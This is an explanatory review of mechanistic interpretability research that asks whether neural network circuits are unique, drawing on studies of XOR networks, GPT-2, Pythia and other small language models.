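Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the assumption on networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, for example:

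XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

To explain the network, we have to specify which gates it uses and which neurons compute them. Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself and then interpret its neurons. Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. The match is perfect if copying those neurons' activations from another input always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change to the algorithm.

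Both approaches produced many answers. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. When they started from the two algorithms above, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

One circuit can have several interpretations because an activation can take many values, while a logic gate outputs only two. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and a neuron's activation is A + B. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes "A and B". The interpretations of all the neurons in a circuit must be consistent with each other, but often more than one set of interpretations is.

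Some of the 85 circuits may be trivial variants, since a working circuit with one useless connection added also counts as perfect. A more serious problem is that the same network matched both algorithms, even though their intermediate steps differ.

The median number of explanations that the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the network had to learn up to four gates at once, as we would expect if the extra gates use up spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

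### Two circuits for the same sentences

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their search learns which connections to keep. It rewards a circuit if it does the task with every other connection set to zero, and if removing it makes the rest of the network fail. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

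For the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that each chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other had 1,289, out of roughly 32,500. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. When the researchers found 20 circuits in this way, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike the backups that take over after an ablation. Their results also fit another reading, in which the circuits are different additions to a small common core. The 11 connections that all 20 circuits share choose the right name over 90% of the time by themselves. Removing one of the circuits left the network choosing the right name about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though the network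 still had all but 96 of a second circuit's connections. An independent mechanism should have kept the task going, unless something else in the network interfered with it.

Chen and colleagues then reduced this core to three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This tiny circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is the copy suppressor, which normally lowers the logit of "Mary". In the tiny circuit, nothing directs the head's attention, so it probably attends to every word equally and suppresses them all. "John" occurs twice, so the head would lower its logit more than that of "Mary", and the circuit would choose "Mary". If so, how the circuit gets the right answer has little to do with how GPT-2 normally gets it.

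Removing any one of the three connections from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Someone who tested the connections one at a time would have dismissed all three as unimportant. The result is also puzzling because the three connections form a chain, so removing one should lower accuracy as much as removing two.

### Faithful circuits that the network can do without

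A faithful circuit can be incomplete, as we saw with the OR gate. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured both things in a five-layer language model that they had trained on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but lets only eight be active at a time, which makes the neurons easier to interpret. For each prompt, they calculated two ratios:

faithfulness = P(word, circuit alone) / P(word, intact model)

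completeness = P(word, circuit removed) / P(word, intact model)

A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and, despite the name, a completeness near 0. Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. The table shows six of these circuits, each at the smallest size that reached that faithfulness.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness | Probability left after removal |
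|---|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 97% | 4% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| tall | 8 | 95% | 53% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

Three neurons are enough for a language model to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but the model still assigns the word a probability of about 90% without them. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant pathways.

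But the "mirror" neurons matter more than they appear to in the table. The intact model gives the word a probability of 99.9%, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Removing the neurons cuts those odds by a factor of roughly a hundred, to about 9 to 1. The word could stay this likely without any duplicates if many neurons each add support for it and a few of them provide enough.

Larger circuits are usually more complete. With 20 neurons, the median probability left after removal was 12%, but for "mirror" it was still 63%.

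### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers sometimes change a model's answer by altering a group of neurons and then present that group as the explanation. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary. A group of twelve neurons has 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, few enough to test them all.

In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters chose between two possible capitals of a country. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the model's logit margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions, and their individual effects were almost perfectly additive. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals.

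But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because these were the nearly constant neurons mentioned earlier. The model depended on their output, but that output did not specify which capital to give.

A second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz patched in activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Patching 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer for most of the questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

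The whole group was rarely needed. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer:

| Model | Questions where the whole group flips the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each do so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 | 7 |

If overwriting either of two separate subsets flips the answer, the model needs both to be mostly intact to answer correctly, which is closer to an AND gate than to an OR gate. The subsets aren't duplicates, because if one could replace the other, overwriting the other would leave the answer unchanged.

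The number of such subsets also depends on the size of the margin. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 when patched. If the margin is 2, patching any five neurons flips the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but the group seems to have a unique core only when the margin is 4.

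Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen3 results. The sample is also small, with at most 11 questions per model. The tests cover only the 12 neurons selected for each question, and other neurons might also have flipped the answer.

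### One mechanism described in too much detail

Many different circuits could still be one mechanism. Telling circuits apart by their individual connections may be like saying that two drivers took different routes across a bridge because they used different lanes.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. Makou and colleagues used a simple copying task. A model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The words in each prompt came either from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the model's training data, or from a mixture of the bands. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

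If we compare only the connections, the models seem to use somewhat different circuits for rare and common words. In every model, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands, but the difference was small. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), the overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Repeating the search for one band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band did.

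The circuits also worked on one another's inputs. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions reached only 12% accuracy alone. Adding the connections found for one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across all five models, the improvement on other bands was 81–97% as large as on the band the connections came from.

A core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy could explain why this core works so well when the connections common to all five conditions work so badly. If the network has two interchangeable connections at some step, and each search keeps one at random, then one of the two must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the larger core always contains a working connection.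 All five searches would keep the same one only 1 time in 16, so the connections common to all five usually include neither.

The 99% figure comes from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections the search selected. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes three of those connections, source-level evaluation keeps all 50. This can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would think these connections were enough, and might not notice that different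 searches had completed the circuit in different ways.

### Whether the test can detect two mechanisms

Evidence that a circuit transfers would mean little if every circuit transferred. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task that requires two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest and answer from a table it memorised during training. In six of the models, ablating groups of attention heads impaired only the copying, and ablating groups of MLPs impaired only the memorised answers.

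When the same search and transfer tests were applied to these six models, circuits from repeated searches for one rule transferred almost perfectly. Between the two rules, overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when both exist, at least in small models where they rely on such different parts.

Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output then followed the prompt that the residual stream came from at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than the transfer tests, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of a 24-layer model, where the residual stream may already contain the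 answer. If it does, the swap would succeed even if the model computed the answer differently in each band.

A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer of 94–99%. But both tasks are simple, and the copying tests could have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points for a band's own circuit. The circuits also don't distinguish between word positions, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions.

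These results show that the search is unstable and that different sets of connections can reproduce the same behaviour. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether the network has independent pathways for that behaviour. To find out, we would have to ablate the alternatives separately and together, as we would for two suspected duplicates.

### How coarse a description should be

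If lists of connections are too detailed, we might describe circuits by their attention heads and MLPs instead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether this gives one circuit per behaviour. They used six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

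They measured how consistent and specific these circuits are. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across prompts, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

| Units | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
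| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to any one task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. These components probably do work that almost any task requires, so we learn little about addition by ablating them. In this case, describing circuits at the coarse level of heads and MLPs merges circuits for different behaviours as well as circuits for the same one.

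Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. This doesn't necessarily mean that different neurons did the same job, since two science questions may require different facts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The choice of search method affected which circuits were found even more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani used two methods to rank heads and MLPs. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A researcher comparing circuits from two published studies could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

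We could use Makou and colleagues' transfer test to choose the level of detail, grouping circuits together if they work equally well on one another's inputs and otherwise separating them. That would remove many spurious differences in where a computation takes place, but it wouldn't settle what the computation is. The two XOR algorithms matched the same small network perfectly, and neither is a less detailed version of the other. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. They note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying entities but identical predictions.
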